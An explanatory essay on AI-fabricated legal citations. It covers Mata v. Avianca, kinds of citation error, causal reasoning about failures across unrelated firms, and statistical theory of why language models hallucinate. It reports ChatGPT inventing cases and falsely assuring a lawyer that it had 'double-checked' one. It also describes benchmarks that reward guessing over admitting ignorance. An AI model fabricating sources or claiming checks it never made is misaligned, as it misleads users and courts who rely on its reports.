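# Fabricated Legal Citations Across Unrelated Law Firms: What They Show About Cause

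## Mata v. Avianca and the kinds of false citation

A fabricated citation is a reference to a court decision or other legal source that does not exist. American lawyers argue largely by pointing to earlier decisions, so an invented decision amounts to invented law. The practice is older than artificial intelligence: *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points to a 2009 federal case in Puerto Rico that discusses a fabricated citation. But it was rare until lawyers and self-represented litigants (people who appear in court without a lawyer) began drafting court papers with language models. These programs, which underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by training on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. False content that a model states as fact is commonly called a "hallucination". Courts have since found hallucinated cases in filings from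 many unrelated law firms.

### How the invented cases reached the court

The filing that made the problem famous came in *Mata v. Avianca*. In June 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, imposed a sanction over it, which is a penalty for misconduct in a case. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late, because the Montreal Convention, the treaty on injuries in international air travel, allows two years. But Avianca had gone into bankruptcy during that time, and Mata's side hoped to show that the bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit.

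Steven Schwartz did the research. He had about thirty years' experience, by his own account all of it in state courts, and knew nothing about the bankruptcy issue. His firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law. It used another database, Fastcase, where its access to federal cases was limited. When Schwartz did not find what he needed there, he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took to be "like a super search engine".

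His first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had stopped the time limit for suing from running. The reply contained general remarks on the treaty and the conclusion he wanted, but no cases. So he asked for them, with prompts such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and, as Castel put it, "the chatbot complied by making them up." ChatGPT was composing new text rather than returning existing documents as a search engine does. Many later products add retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents and the model writes from the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinate.

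Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, signed the filing on March 1, 2023. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not open any of the cases it cited.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and listed seven by name. The most important was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. They reported finding no case "bearing any resemblance to it," as quoted in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023), a software developer's reconstruction of events from the court's public file. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Castel then searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce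 copies of nine decisions.

The lawyers handed in eight decisions, some only as excerpts. Willison noticed that the first five exhibits were screenshots with a ChatGPT button visible. Avianca's lawyers looked up the docket numbers on two of the supposed appeals court decisions in PACER, the federal courts' online records system, and found different cases. On May 4, in *Order to Show Cause*, Castel (2023) told LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished, and described six of the decisions as "bogus judicial decisions with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". No one on Mata's side admitted where the decisions came from until May 25.

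Schwartz tried to verify one of the cases by asking ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". In the reply, which Willison reproduces, ChatGPT said that "upon double-checking" the case did exist and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It had not double-checked anything. It is less clear when Schwartz asked. In his first affidavit, he implied that ChatGPT's assurances had misled him before he submitted the cases. In his second, he said he had asked after the order of May 4, when he already suspected that the case was not real. Castel counted the change of story against him.

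The more telling check was Schwartz's search for the full text of *Varghese*, which correctly turned up nothing. His testimony leaves open whether he searched before the March filing or only before the April one. Either way, because he "just never thought it could be made up," as he told the court, he reasoned that the case might be unpublished or under appeal.

### The duty to check, and the $5,000

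Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a signed paper to a federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. When a lawyer in the District of Arizona (2025) redacted the names of the other attorneys who had worked on her brief, the court did not object, because the rule applies to whoever signs, regardless of who did the drafting. Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign without considering what their signature means, and LoDuca is a fair example.

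In July 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied the profession's existing ethics rules to generative AI tools. The opinion allows the amount of checking to vary with the tool and the task, but before submitting anything to a court, a lawyer must review the model's output, including citations, and correct the errors. The opinion is guidance, since the states set the binding conduct rules.

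Castel had raised the question of sanctions in *Mata* himself, so binding precedent allowed him to penalize the lawyers only if he found "subjective bad faith", which is much worse than careless research. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that the test would have been whether they had acted unreasonably. Castel found bad faith in both lawyers. LoDuca had made no inquiry, had sworn to an affidavit he knew nothing about, and had lied about going on vacation to get more time. Schwartz knew there was a high probability that *Varghese* did not exist and avoided confirming it.

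Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a total of $5,000, and to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion. He said the record would look quite different if they had told the truth in March or April. Much of the penalty was for what the lawyers did after the original mistake, so it is a poor measure of the mistake itself.

### Why a false citation looks right

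The citation for Castel's opinion begins with the parties' names, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, and continues with 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 461 (S.D.N.Y. 2023). After the names comes the opinion's location, which is volume 678 of the third series of the Federal Supplement, at page 443. The Federal Supplement is a reporter, a numbered set of volumes in which a publisher prints decisions. The second page number, 461, is the pincite, the exact page that supports the point. The parentheses contain the court, the Southern District of New York, and the year. A decision that no reporter has printed usually has a database number instead, such as 2019 WL 4639462, where WL stands for Westlaw.

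The parts of a citation have to agree with one another, and a reader cannot tell from the page whether they do. The citation for the invented opinion *Varghese* was 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). Volume 925 of that reporter exists and prints decisions from 2019, but page 1339 falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from a different appeals court. The docket number was also real but belonged to a different appeal. Two of the three judges named sit on the Eleventh Circuit. The text was much less convincing than the citation. Anyone who read a page or two would have noticed a problem, because the opinion opens with a claim over the death of one Varghese and then moves on to another who lost his seat on an overbooked flight.

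Looking a case up is simple. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* suggests searching a case database for the name alone, then for the number alone, and comparing the results. Checking the cited page in a print reporter works just as well. Free Law Project's free *Citation Lookup and Verification API* compares every citation in a block of text with about 18 million in CourtListener, the nonprofit's open collection of opinions.

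One such search takes perhaps a minute, so checking the nine decisions Castel asked for would take about ten minutes. Liu and colleagues found nearly 28,000 distinct citations in 323 federal appeals briefs, or about 87 per brief. At a minute each, confirming that the cases exist would take an hour and a half per brief. Full verification also requires opening each source to confirm that the brief describes it accurately, which would take about fourteen hours at ten minutes per source. A citation may be real even if a search fails to find it. About 10% of the citations in those briefs, all written before ChatGPT, were missing from CourtListener, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial services can charge up to $100 per query.

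For a few days in June 2023, a search could even have made the fake *Varghese* case look real. Castel had attached it to his opinion as an appendix, and according to the UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis at first included its full text, with its citations linked.

### Five kinds of error

An invented case is only one way a citation can be false. Liu and colleagues sort the errors they found in court filings into five kinds, and *Varghese* and the citations inside it include examples of four of them.

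1. The case does not exist. *Varghese* itself belongs here. So does *Perry v. City of Indianapolis*, from a 2025 brief, which a magistrate judge in the Southern District of Indiana's *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center* called "a rather bizarre amalgamation of several cases". Its docket number was real, but nobody called Perry was a party to that case.
2. The name and the number belong to different cases. *Varghese* cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* at 516 F.3d 1237. There is a Supreme Court decision called *Zicherman*, at 516 U.S. 217, but the number given leads to a case about the Miccosukee Tribe.
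3. The exact page is wrong. A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga* cites page 67 of the Supreme Court's *Benson* decision for something on page 68.
4. The quotation is false. *Varghese* quotes *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court case, for a sentence about the Montreal Convention that the decision does not contain.
5. The case is real but does not support the point. *Varghese* relies on *In re Rimstat* for the effect of bankruptcy on other lawsuits. *Rimstat* is about Rule 11 sanctions for lawyers' misconduct.

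The term "misrepresented authority" covers false quotations and misstated holdings, and distinguishes them from fabricated citations. Other classifications are also in use. Lexis has been planning labels for four kinds of hallucination, but none for a wrong page.

That omission is defensible, because a wrong page is weak evidence that anyone used a model. The *Gametek* brief dates from before 2022, and its wrong page was a human error. The brief also misquotes its source, writing "so theoretical and broad" instead of "so abstract and sweeping". People have always made such errors, but a whole fabricated appeals court decision, with a panel of judges and a story, is much harder to explain as a typing mistake.

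The kinds also differ in how hard they are to find. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup exposes a missing case or a mismatched name. Finding a wrong page, a false quotation or a misstated holding requires someone to open the opinion. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reprints one appeals court's formula, under which a lawyer owes $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or misstatement of the law. Fifteen invented citations and nine invented quotations came to $16,500, but the court capped the total at $10,000 and so did not count the misstatements of law.

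Experienced people can miss misrepresented authority. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), an Assistant United States Attorney, a lawyer for the federal government, filed a brief that his opponent said contained fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. The court checked and agreed.

### The question of cause

*Mata* offers evidence for several explanations. ChatGPT invented the cases and kept inventing them for as long as Schwartz asked. The firm had given him a research service that was inadequate for the task, and the lawyer who signed the filing had not read the cases. Unfamiliar law and a deadline that the court had already moved once added pressure. Because all these factors were present at once, the case cannot show how much each one mattered or whether any one of them would have been enough.

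Other cases soon followed Mata v. Avianca. By the start of June 2026, Damien Charlotin's public database held 1,058 matters from the United States alone, and lawyers were responsible for about 40% of them. Many of those lawyers had never met, worked in different fields of law and used different software. When so many unrelated firms fail in the same way, is the main cause the models, the firms, pressures that all lawyers share, or some combination of these?

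## What the same failure in unrelated firms can prove

The argument for blaming the models starts from what the firms have in common. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. The firms that filed fabricated citations did not influence one another.
2. They differ in size, country, field of law and the care they take.
3. They share one relevant circumstance, which is that they drafted with a language model.
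4. When unconnected cases differ in every relevant respect but one, the circumstance they share is probably the cause.
5. So language models are probably the cause.

The firms do seem to have acted independently. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists matters involving invented authorities from Western Australia, Manchester and Maine that came before the *Mata* ruling of June 22, 2023. The Australian decision dates from May 8, before Mata's side had admitted where its invented cases came from. All three matters involved self-represented litigants, so they show people failing independently, though not law firms. Once *Mata* became famous, it should have reduced the number of repeats. Willison (2025), in a blog post named after the database, recalls expecting the story to "inoculate" many lawyers, and calls that naive.

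The firms are not varied enough to support the argument. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analyses 114 American cases up to October 2025, involving 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

The cases in Charlotin's database share a tool partly because of how he selected them. The database covers decisions about false material from generative AI, not fake citations in general, so almost every entry would involve a language model even if lawyers were inventing just as many cases by hand. Fabricated citations were rare before language models, which supports the premise better than the database does.

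### Mill's method and Reichenbach's principle

The rule in the fourth premise is close to the Method of Agreement, which the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic*. Under this method, if several instances of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause or its effect. Mill used capital letters for circumstances and small letters for outcomes. If A, B and C lead to a, b and c, and A, D and E lead to a, d and e, then A looks like the cause of a.

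Mill thought this inference uncertain because an effect can have more than one cause. One firm's fabricated citations might result from an inadequate research subscription and another's from a partner who signs without reading, while the factor the firms share had no effect. The remedy is to collect instances that differ as much as possible. If the shared factor is present in all of them, either it is the cause or each instance has a different cause.

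Mill held that once an observation is secure, a thousand more of the same kind add nothing, and that one instance lacking some circumstance present in all the others is worth more than the thousand. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the total in Charlotin's database at 2,334 cases in November 2026, but by Mill's standard the variety of those cases matters more than their number. Another hundred fabricated citations from lawyers practising alone would not rule out any possible cause, but one from a firm of 1,000 lawyers shows that the failure does not require a small firm.

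Even with varied instances, the method shows only that A is the cause "or another effect of the same cause". This is a serious problem here because a lawyer who is short of time may turn to a chatbot and skip the checking for the same reason. Chatbot use would then accompany unchecked filings partly because time pressure caused both. Mill relied on the Method of Difference to settle such a doubt, comparing two instances that are alike in everything except A.

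Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, put the search for a shared cause in terms of probability. If both lamps in a room go out at once, he wrote in a passage quoted by Hofer-Szabó, in *The Common Cause Principle*, we suspect a burned-out fuse, because two bulbs would rarely fail together by chance. In its formal version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out, the principle concerns two events X and Y that occur together more often than chance would allow:

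p(X and Y) > p(X) × p(Y)

If neither X nor Y causes the other, they have a common cause Z. Both are more probable when Z occurs than when it does not. Once we know whether Z occurred, learning that X happened does not change the probability of Y. Reichenbach described this as Z "screening off" X from Y.

His example was a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady often fall ill on the same night. Suppose the food they share is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of illness after tainted food and a 10% chance otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the shared food raises this to 7.3%. Yet when both are ill on a particular night, the probability that the food was tainted is only 88%. The encyclopedia concludes that the principle supports claims about a type of event, not about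 one occasion. Similarly, a common cause across the legal profession would not establish what went wrong at any one firm.

The principle also requires a correlation, which a list of similar failures does not establish. Fish and chips and tempura both descend from a Moorish dish, but the encyclopedia does not count them as an instance of the principle because there are no probabilities to compare. For law firms, we can compare probabilities using the filing dates. Invented citations were rare at first, but Liu and colleagues have since identified over 1,000 filings that contain them. Over the past twenty years, then, the months in which one firm filed an invented case were mostly months in which other firms did too.

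Whatever explains that pattern must have changed around the time ChatGPT appeared. Deadlines are much older, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But ChatGPT brought both software that invents cases and a new habit of filing text that nobody in the firm had researched. Because these arrived together, we can't tell from the dates which one explains the pattern.

### Four hypotheses

The model hypothesis is that language models have a general tendency to invent plausible citations, and that ordinary users will pass some of them on wherever they work. If it is right, users who are not lawyers should make the same error, models should invent cases in tests that involve no law firm, and the failure rate should change when the models change. Charlotin leans towards this hypothesis. He told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue", and he largely credits better models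 and tools for the fall in recorded cases during 2026.

Alternatively, each failure might come from a defect in the particular firm, such as the limited database access at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman. If so, the same names should recur, failures should cluster in badly run practices, and we should not see many firms start failing at the same time. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including one with four in 30 days. So few repeat offenders is weak evidence either way, because lawyers have good reason to start checking citations after a court punishes them.

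The shared-pressure hypothesis holds that the main cause is heavy caseloads, deadlines and the push to adopt AI, which affect lawyers in every kind of firm. It predicts more failures where workloads are heaviest. If pressure were enough by itself, courts would also have seen many invented cases before 2022. The excuses in 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* include family emergencies and demands to take on more work. Most often, the lawyers blamed their assistants, which fits poor supervision at one firm as well as pressure on the whole profession.

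The interaction hypothesis combines these. Models invent cases, and habits or pressures determine whether anyone catches them. The hypothesis predicts that a worse model will do far more harm in an office that does not check citations than in one that does, and that fixing either the model or the checking will remove most of the failures. Pfefferkorn gives a similar explanation, that overworked lawyers in small practices turn to tools that are less reliable than the lawyers believe.

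A successful remedy would not show which hypothesis is right. Warren (2025), writing for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI tools, calls better lawyering the cure in *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings*. Better lawyering may well solve the problem, because a lawyer who opens every cited case will catch the invented ones. But a model that stopped inventing cases would also solve it.

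### A worked example

Bayes' theorem can measure how much the recurrence proves. The updated odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Take ten unrelated firms, chosen without regard to whether anything went wrong, that drafted court papers with a chatbot for a year. Three of them filed a fabricated citation. Compare three explanations:

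- Firm faults: a firm fails only if it has some rare defect of its own, which gives each firm a 1% chance of failing.
- The model: 80% of the firms receive an invented case in a draft, and 25% of those fail to catch it. Each firm's chance of failing is 0.80 × 0.25, or 20%.
- A shared human habit: only 25% of the firms receive an invented case, but 80% of those fail to catch it, because lawyers everywhere trust fluent text. The chance is 0.25 × 0.80, again 20%.

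If each firm fails with probability p, the probability that exactly three of the ten fail is 120 × p³ × (1 − p)⁷. This is about 0.0001 if firm faults are the cause and 0.20 under each of the other two explanations, a likelihood ratio of about 1,800 to 1 against firm faults. Someone who initially gave firm faults a 50% probability and the other explanations 25% each would now give firm faults about 0.06% and the others just under 50% each.

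The recurrence therefore makes firm faults a very unlikely cause, but it doesn't change how likely the model is relative to the habit. The count depends only on how often models invent cases multiplied by how often people miss them, and many pairs of rates give the same product. Slightly different numbers would do little to separate the two explanations. If the habit gave each firm a 15% chance of the failure instead of 20%, the evidence would favour the model by only about three to two.

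Someone who blames faults in individual firms could argue that such faults are common, perhaps present in one firm in five, but that would explain the failures by a shared habit rather than by anything peculiar to one firm.

There is a similar dispute over what caused the rise in lawsuits by people without lawyers. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, the increase appeared in 44 of 50 American states at once, which rules out local explanations. National causes other than AI are still possible. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to the economic turmoil of the same period, when rising consumer debt and defaults could also have driven people into court.

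### Firms that used the same models without incident

The example assumed that someone picked the ten firms without knowing whether they had failed, but firms appear in court records because they failed. Three failures among ten firms are strong evidence against rare individual defects, while three among 10,000 would be fewer than those defects alone should produce, since a 1% chance at each firm would lead to about 100 failures.

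Uneventful uses of AI are probably very common. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work, and a survey in which 96% of summer associates said they used AI on the job. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, "all things considered".

Political scientists have studied the same mistake. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, took three well-known studies that had looked only at countries or cases with the outcome of interest, and tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome. Geddes reached different conclusions from the originals each time. For law firms, the danger is easy to state. If the firms that failed and the firms that did not were using the same model, the model cannot explain the difference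 between them. Something else must, such as a second reader or plain luck. The model could still explain why failures became common after ChatGPT's release, which is a separate question. (Courts also miss some errors, so a firm with no recorded incident may simply have escaped notice.)

### One product or all language models

"The model caused it" could mean that one product has a fault, which lawyers could avoid by switching to another. It could also mean that all language models tend to invent citations, in which case switching would only change how often this happens.

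Court cases are weak evidence for the broader reading. The tool was identified in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases. Of those 34, 18 involved ChatGPT, but others involved Claude, Gemini, Copilot and the AI tools of Westlaw and Lexis. ChatGPT's lead may just reflect its popularity.

Tests give more direct evidence. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models from seven developers for scholarly references and checked the replies against three databases. Every model fabricated some references, but the rate varied by model from 11.4% to 56.8%. The rate also varies between versions of a single product. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, and the share of false citations fell from around 25% in early versions to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

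One explanation for why separate companies' products might fail alike is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm and so fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a related idea, the component sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same parts or training data share their errors. There is evidence of shared errors outside law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It suggests that the reasons are overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar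 architecture.

These figures are less decisive than they look. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree too much depends on what a researcher assumes independent models would do. Some questions mislead almost everyone, so even independent models may give the same wrong answer. The correlation studies also measure agreement on particular wrong answers, while firms can share the problem of invented citations without filing the same invented case.

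### Comparisons that could separate the hypotheses

Each of the following comparisons holds some of the candidate causes fixed while another varies, as Mill's Method of Difference requires.

- Models tested with no law firm involved. Any invented cases must come from the model and the prompt, not from a lawyer's deadline. Naser also ran 3,030 trials that did not ask for references, and they produced no formal citations at all. Naser infers that prompts induce the fabrication, but a model that offers no citations has no opportunity to get one wrong.
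- Lawyers and other users of the same models. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in nearly 300 language-technology papers from 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 in 14 papers, all from the most recent years. That counts against pressures peculiar to lawyers, though researchers have deadlines too.
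- Firms that filed invented cases and similar firms that used the same model without incident. If the two groups differ in staffing or review, those differences become candidates for what lets an error through.
- The same kinds of firm using different models. If failures follow the model while workload and court penalties stay constant, the model hypothesis gains.
- Lawyers using the same model under different workloads. Reichenbach's screening-off helps here. If the model were the only common cause, failures among its users would be independent of one another. If they still bunched together in busy months, another shared cause would be at work.
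- Briefs with and without a compulsory check. A firm could draft all its briefs with one model and choose at random which ones a second person verifies. Counting the invented cases in the drafts, and then those that survive in each group, would measure separately the two rates that a court's tally of failures multiplies together.

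## Why language models invent plausible cases

A language model writes by choosing one small piece of text at a time. These pieces, or tokens, are words or fragments of words and numbers. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, the software picks one of the likelier ones, and the process starts again with that token added. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

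p̂(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p̂(w₁) × p̂(w₂ | w₁) × … × p̂(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in order, p̂ is the probability the model assigns, and the upright bar means "given".

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of text and adjusts it to give a higher probability to whichever token came next. This produces a "base model". In post-training, the developer uses sample dialogues and ratings of answers to turn the base model into an assistant.

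In pretraining, a language model sees only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model learns whatever follows a pattern. Spelling does, so large models rarely misspell. OpenAI compares facts that follow no pattern to pets' birthdays. Even if software were trained on pet photos labelled with birthdays, it could not learn to work out a birthday from a photo, however advanced it was. A model can learn the form of a legal citation because it is as regular as spelling, but the page number is about as arbitrary as a pet's birthday.

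### One invented citation, token by token

The invented case in *Mata* was cited as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). Nobody has published the model's probabilities for that citation, so the figures below are illustrative.

Schwartz had asked for cases about a passenger's late claim against an airline. In legal writing, a case name is the natural continuation, with one party, "v.", and then another party. Thousands of surnames would have fit, so "Varghese" may have had a probability of one in several thousand. After it, "v." was close to certain, and an airline was the obvious defendant. Next came a comma and a volume number, and any number up to 999 would have looked normal. "F.3d" was also easy to predict, since federal appeals court decisions of that period appear in that reporter.

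The model then generated the page number, 1339. The page on which a decision starts depends on how much space the earlier decisions in the volume fill, which can't be worked out from other citations. If a volume has 1,400 pages, a model that has not memorised the case can do little better than give each page a chance of 1 in 1,400. But the chance that some page number would come next was nearly 100%, because one almost always follows "F.3d" in the training text.

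The ending, "(11th Cir. 2019)", also mostly followed a pattern. Only about a dozen courts were likely, and volume 925 does contain decisions from 2019, which a model can learn from other citations to that volume. The parts of the citation that followed a pattern were therefore right, but no pattern could supply the page number, and the one given belonged to another case.

The same thing happens with academic references. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, DeepSeek one about algebraic methods, and Llama one about learning and playing games. All three were wrong, but they sounded like computer science dissertations, and each came with a university and a year. When the team asked another DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday,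 "if you know", it gave three different dates in three attempts. The model spreads probability over many answers, so each attempt can produce a different one, and two firms that ask the same question may receive different invented cases.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, attribute invented facts to the limits of what a model can learn from a finite amount of text. Token-by-token generation can also leave a model with no true way to continue. Once it has written "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", for example, no true citation can follow. Kalai and Vempala accept that this may matter for the kind of network now in use, because of its computational limits. They reject it as a statistical explanation because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for one token after another, and because people also speak one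 word at a time.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved a minimum rate of hallucination for calibrated base models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if a statement it produces with probability z makes up, on average, a fraction z of real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because a model predicts real text better when it matches the proportions of that text.

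Their setting is generous to the model. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the world does not change, and no user writes a misleading prompt. The facts are arbitrary, so knowing some of them gives no clue to the others. Even so, with a probability of at least 99%,

h ≥ M − c − 300 × F/W − 7/√n

where

- h is the share of the model's output that is false;
- n is the number of training documents;
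- M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in those documents, divided by n;
- c is the model's miscalibration, which is zero if it is perfectly calibrated;
- F is the number of true facts, and W the number of plausible false ones.

There are vastly more ways to write a false citation than a true one, so F/W is tiny. With enough documents, the last term is also small, so h cannot be much lower than M.

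M comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher notes the species of 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, M estimates how much real writing concerns facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model has to produce statements about such facts about as often as real writers do. Because the model doesn't have the facts those writers had, nearly all its statements of this kind are false.

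No one could prove a much higher minimum, because Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate no higher than M.

"False" has a narrow meaning in this framework. *Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, points out that a fact here is any statement in the body of documents the training text comes from. By that standard, *Varghese* might now count as a fact, because Castel attached the invented opinion to his ruling.

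### Judging a citation and writing one

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues covers errors in general. It compares writing a true statement with an easier task, which is looking at a statement and judging whether it is valid. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test: count an item as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. The result is

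err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of false statements in what the model writes, m is the share of test items that it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last symbol, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between two shares, the share of the model's own output that it would count as valid and the share of real text that it would count as valid. If a model misjudges 10% of citations in such a test, and the other two terms are negligible, at least 20% of the citations it writes will be false.

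The factor of two comes from the two ways of failing the test. If the model classifies a false statement as valid, the mistake adds 1/(2|E|) to m, because the |E| false statements fill half the test. But the model produces that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which adds more than twice as much to err. The model can also give true statements too little probability. A calibrated model still has to produce low-probability statements as often as they occur in real text, but true statements can account for only a little of that output, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest is false.

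The proof applies to any model fitted to the distribution of real text, regardless of how a company builds its networks or whether the model predicts the next word. The theory therefore predicts that different companies' base models would invent things even if they shared no training data.

### A worked example with little-cited cases

Kalai and colleagues also extended the earlier result to include prompts and the answer "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

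err ≥ sr − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of question-and-answer examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Suppose someone asks a language model where a court decision is printed. To use invented numbers, say the training text gives the location of little-cited cases 20 million times, and 8 million of those mentions are each the only mention of a case.

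- The singleton rate is 8 million divided by 20 million, or 0.40.
- With 900 volumes of 1,400 pages there are over a million wrong answers per case, so 2/w is practically zero.
- With N at 20 million, the third term is about 0.03.
- Let δ be 0.02.

The error rate is then at least 0.40 − 0.03 − 0.02, or 35%.

If we add 80 million mentions of famous decisions, each of which appears thousands of times, the singleton rate among the added mentions is zero, and so is the formula's minimum error rate for them. For the two groups together, the singleton rate is 0.08 and the minimum error rate falls to about 4.5%. A lawyer who tried the model on well-known cases might find it reliable, then encounter the 35% error rate on an obscure point such as Schwartz's bankruptcy question.

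Kalai and Vempala raise a serious objection to applying their own theory to citations. Authors want readers, so a book or article usually appears in many places, such as web pages, CVs and indexes. Few references should be singletons, so the theory gives no statistical reason for a model to invent them. They suspect the cause is limited capacity, because a model has to store references along with everything else it learns and may not store them exactly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and call a neural network less reliable than a database of publication titles.

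They treat this as a case of using the wrong kind of model for the task. Their simplest example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from only the two before it. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of", even though the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

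Language models probably invent cases both because some decisions are missing from their training text and because the models fail to retain some that are there. A leading case appears in thousands of later opinions, while a routine ruling that no one has cited may appear once in public text, or never. A larger or better-designed model can store more of its training text, but it cannot recover the page number of a case that was not in that text.

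### Why later training keeps the habit

Post-training reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it, even though developers can reward a model for answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring of the tests that developers compete on. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

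A leaderboard that counts only correct answers can mislead, as results from two OpenAI models show. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, was right 24% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, was right 22% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. Such a leaderboard would put o4-mini two points ahead, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

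In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the usual scoring would discourage a developer from adopting a remedy. They added a simple check to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The percentages below are calculated from the scores they report on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, for the ordinary version of the test, in which the models are not told how they are scored.

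| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by between a third and two-thirds, yet it made every model look worse on accuracy.

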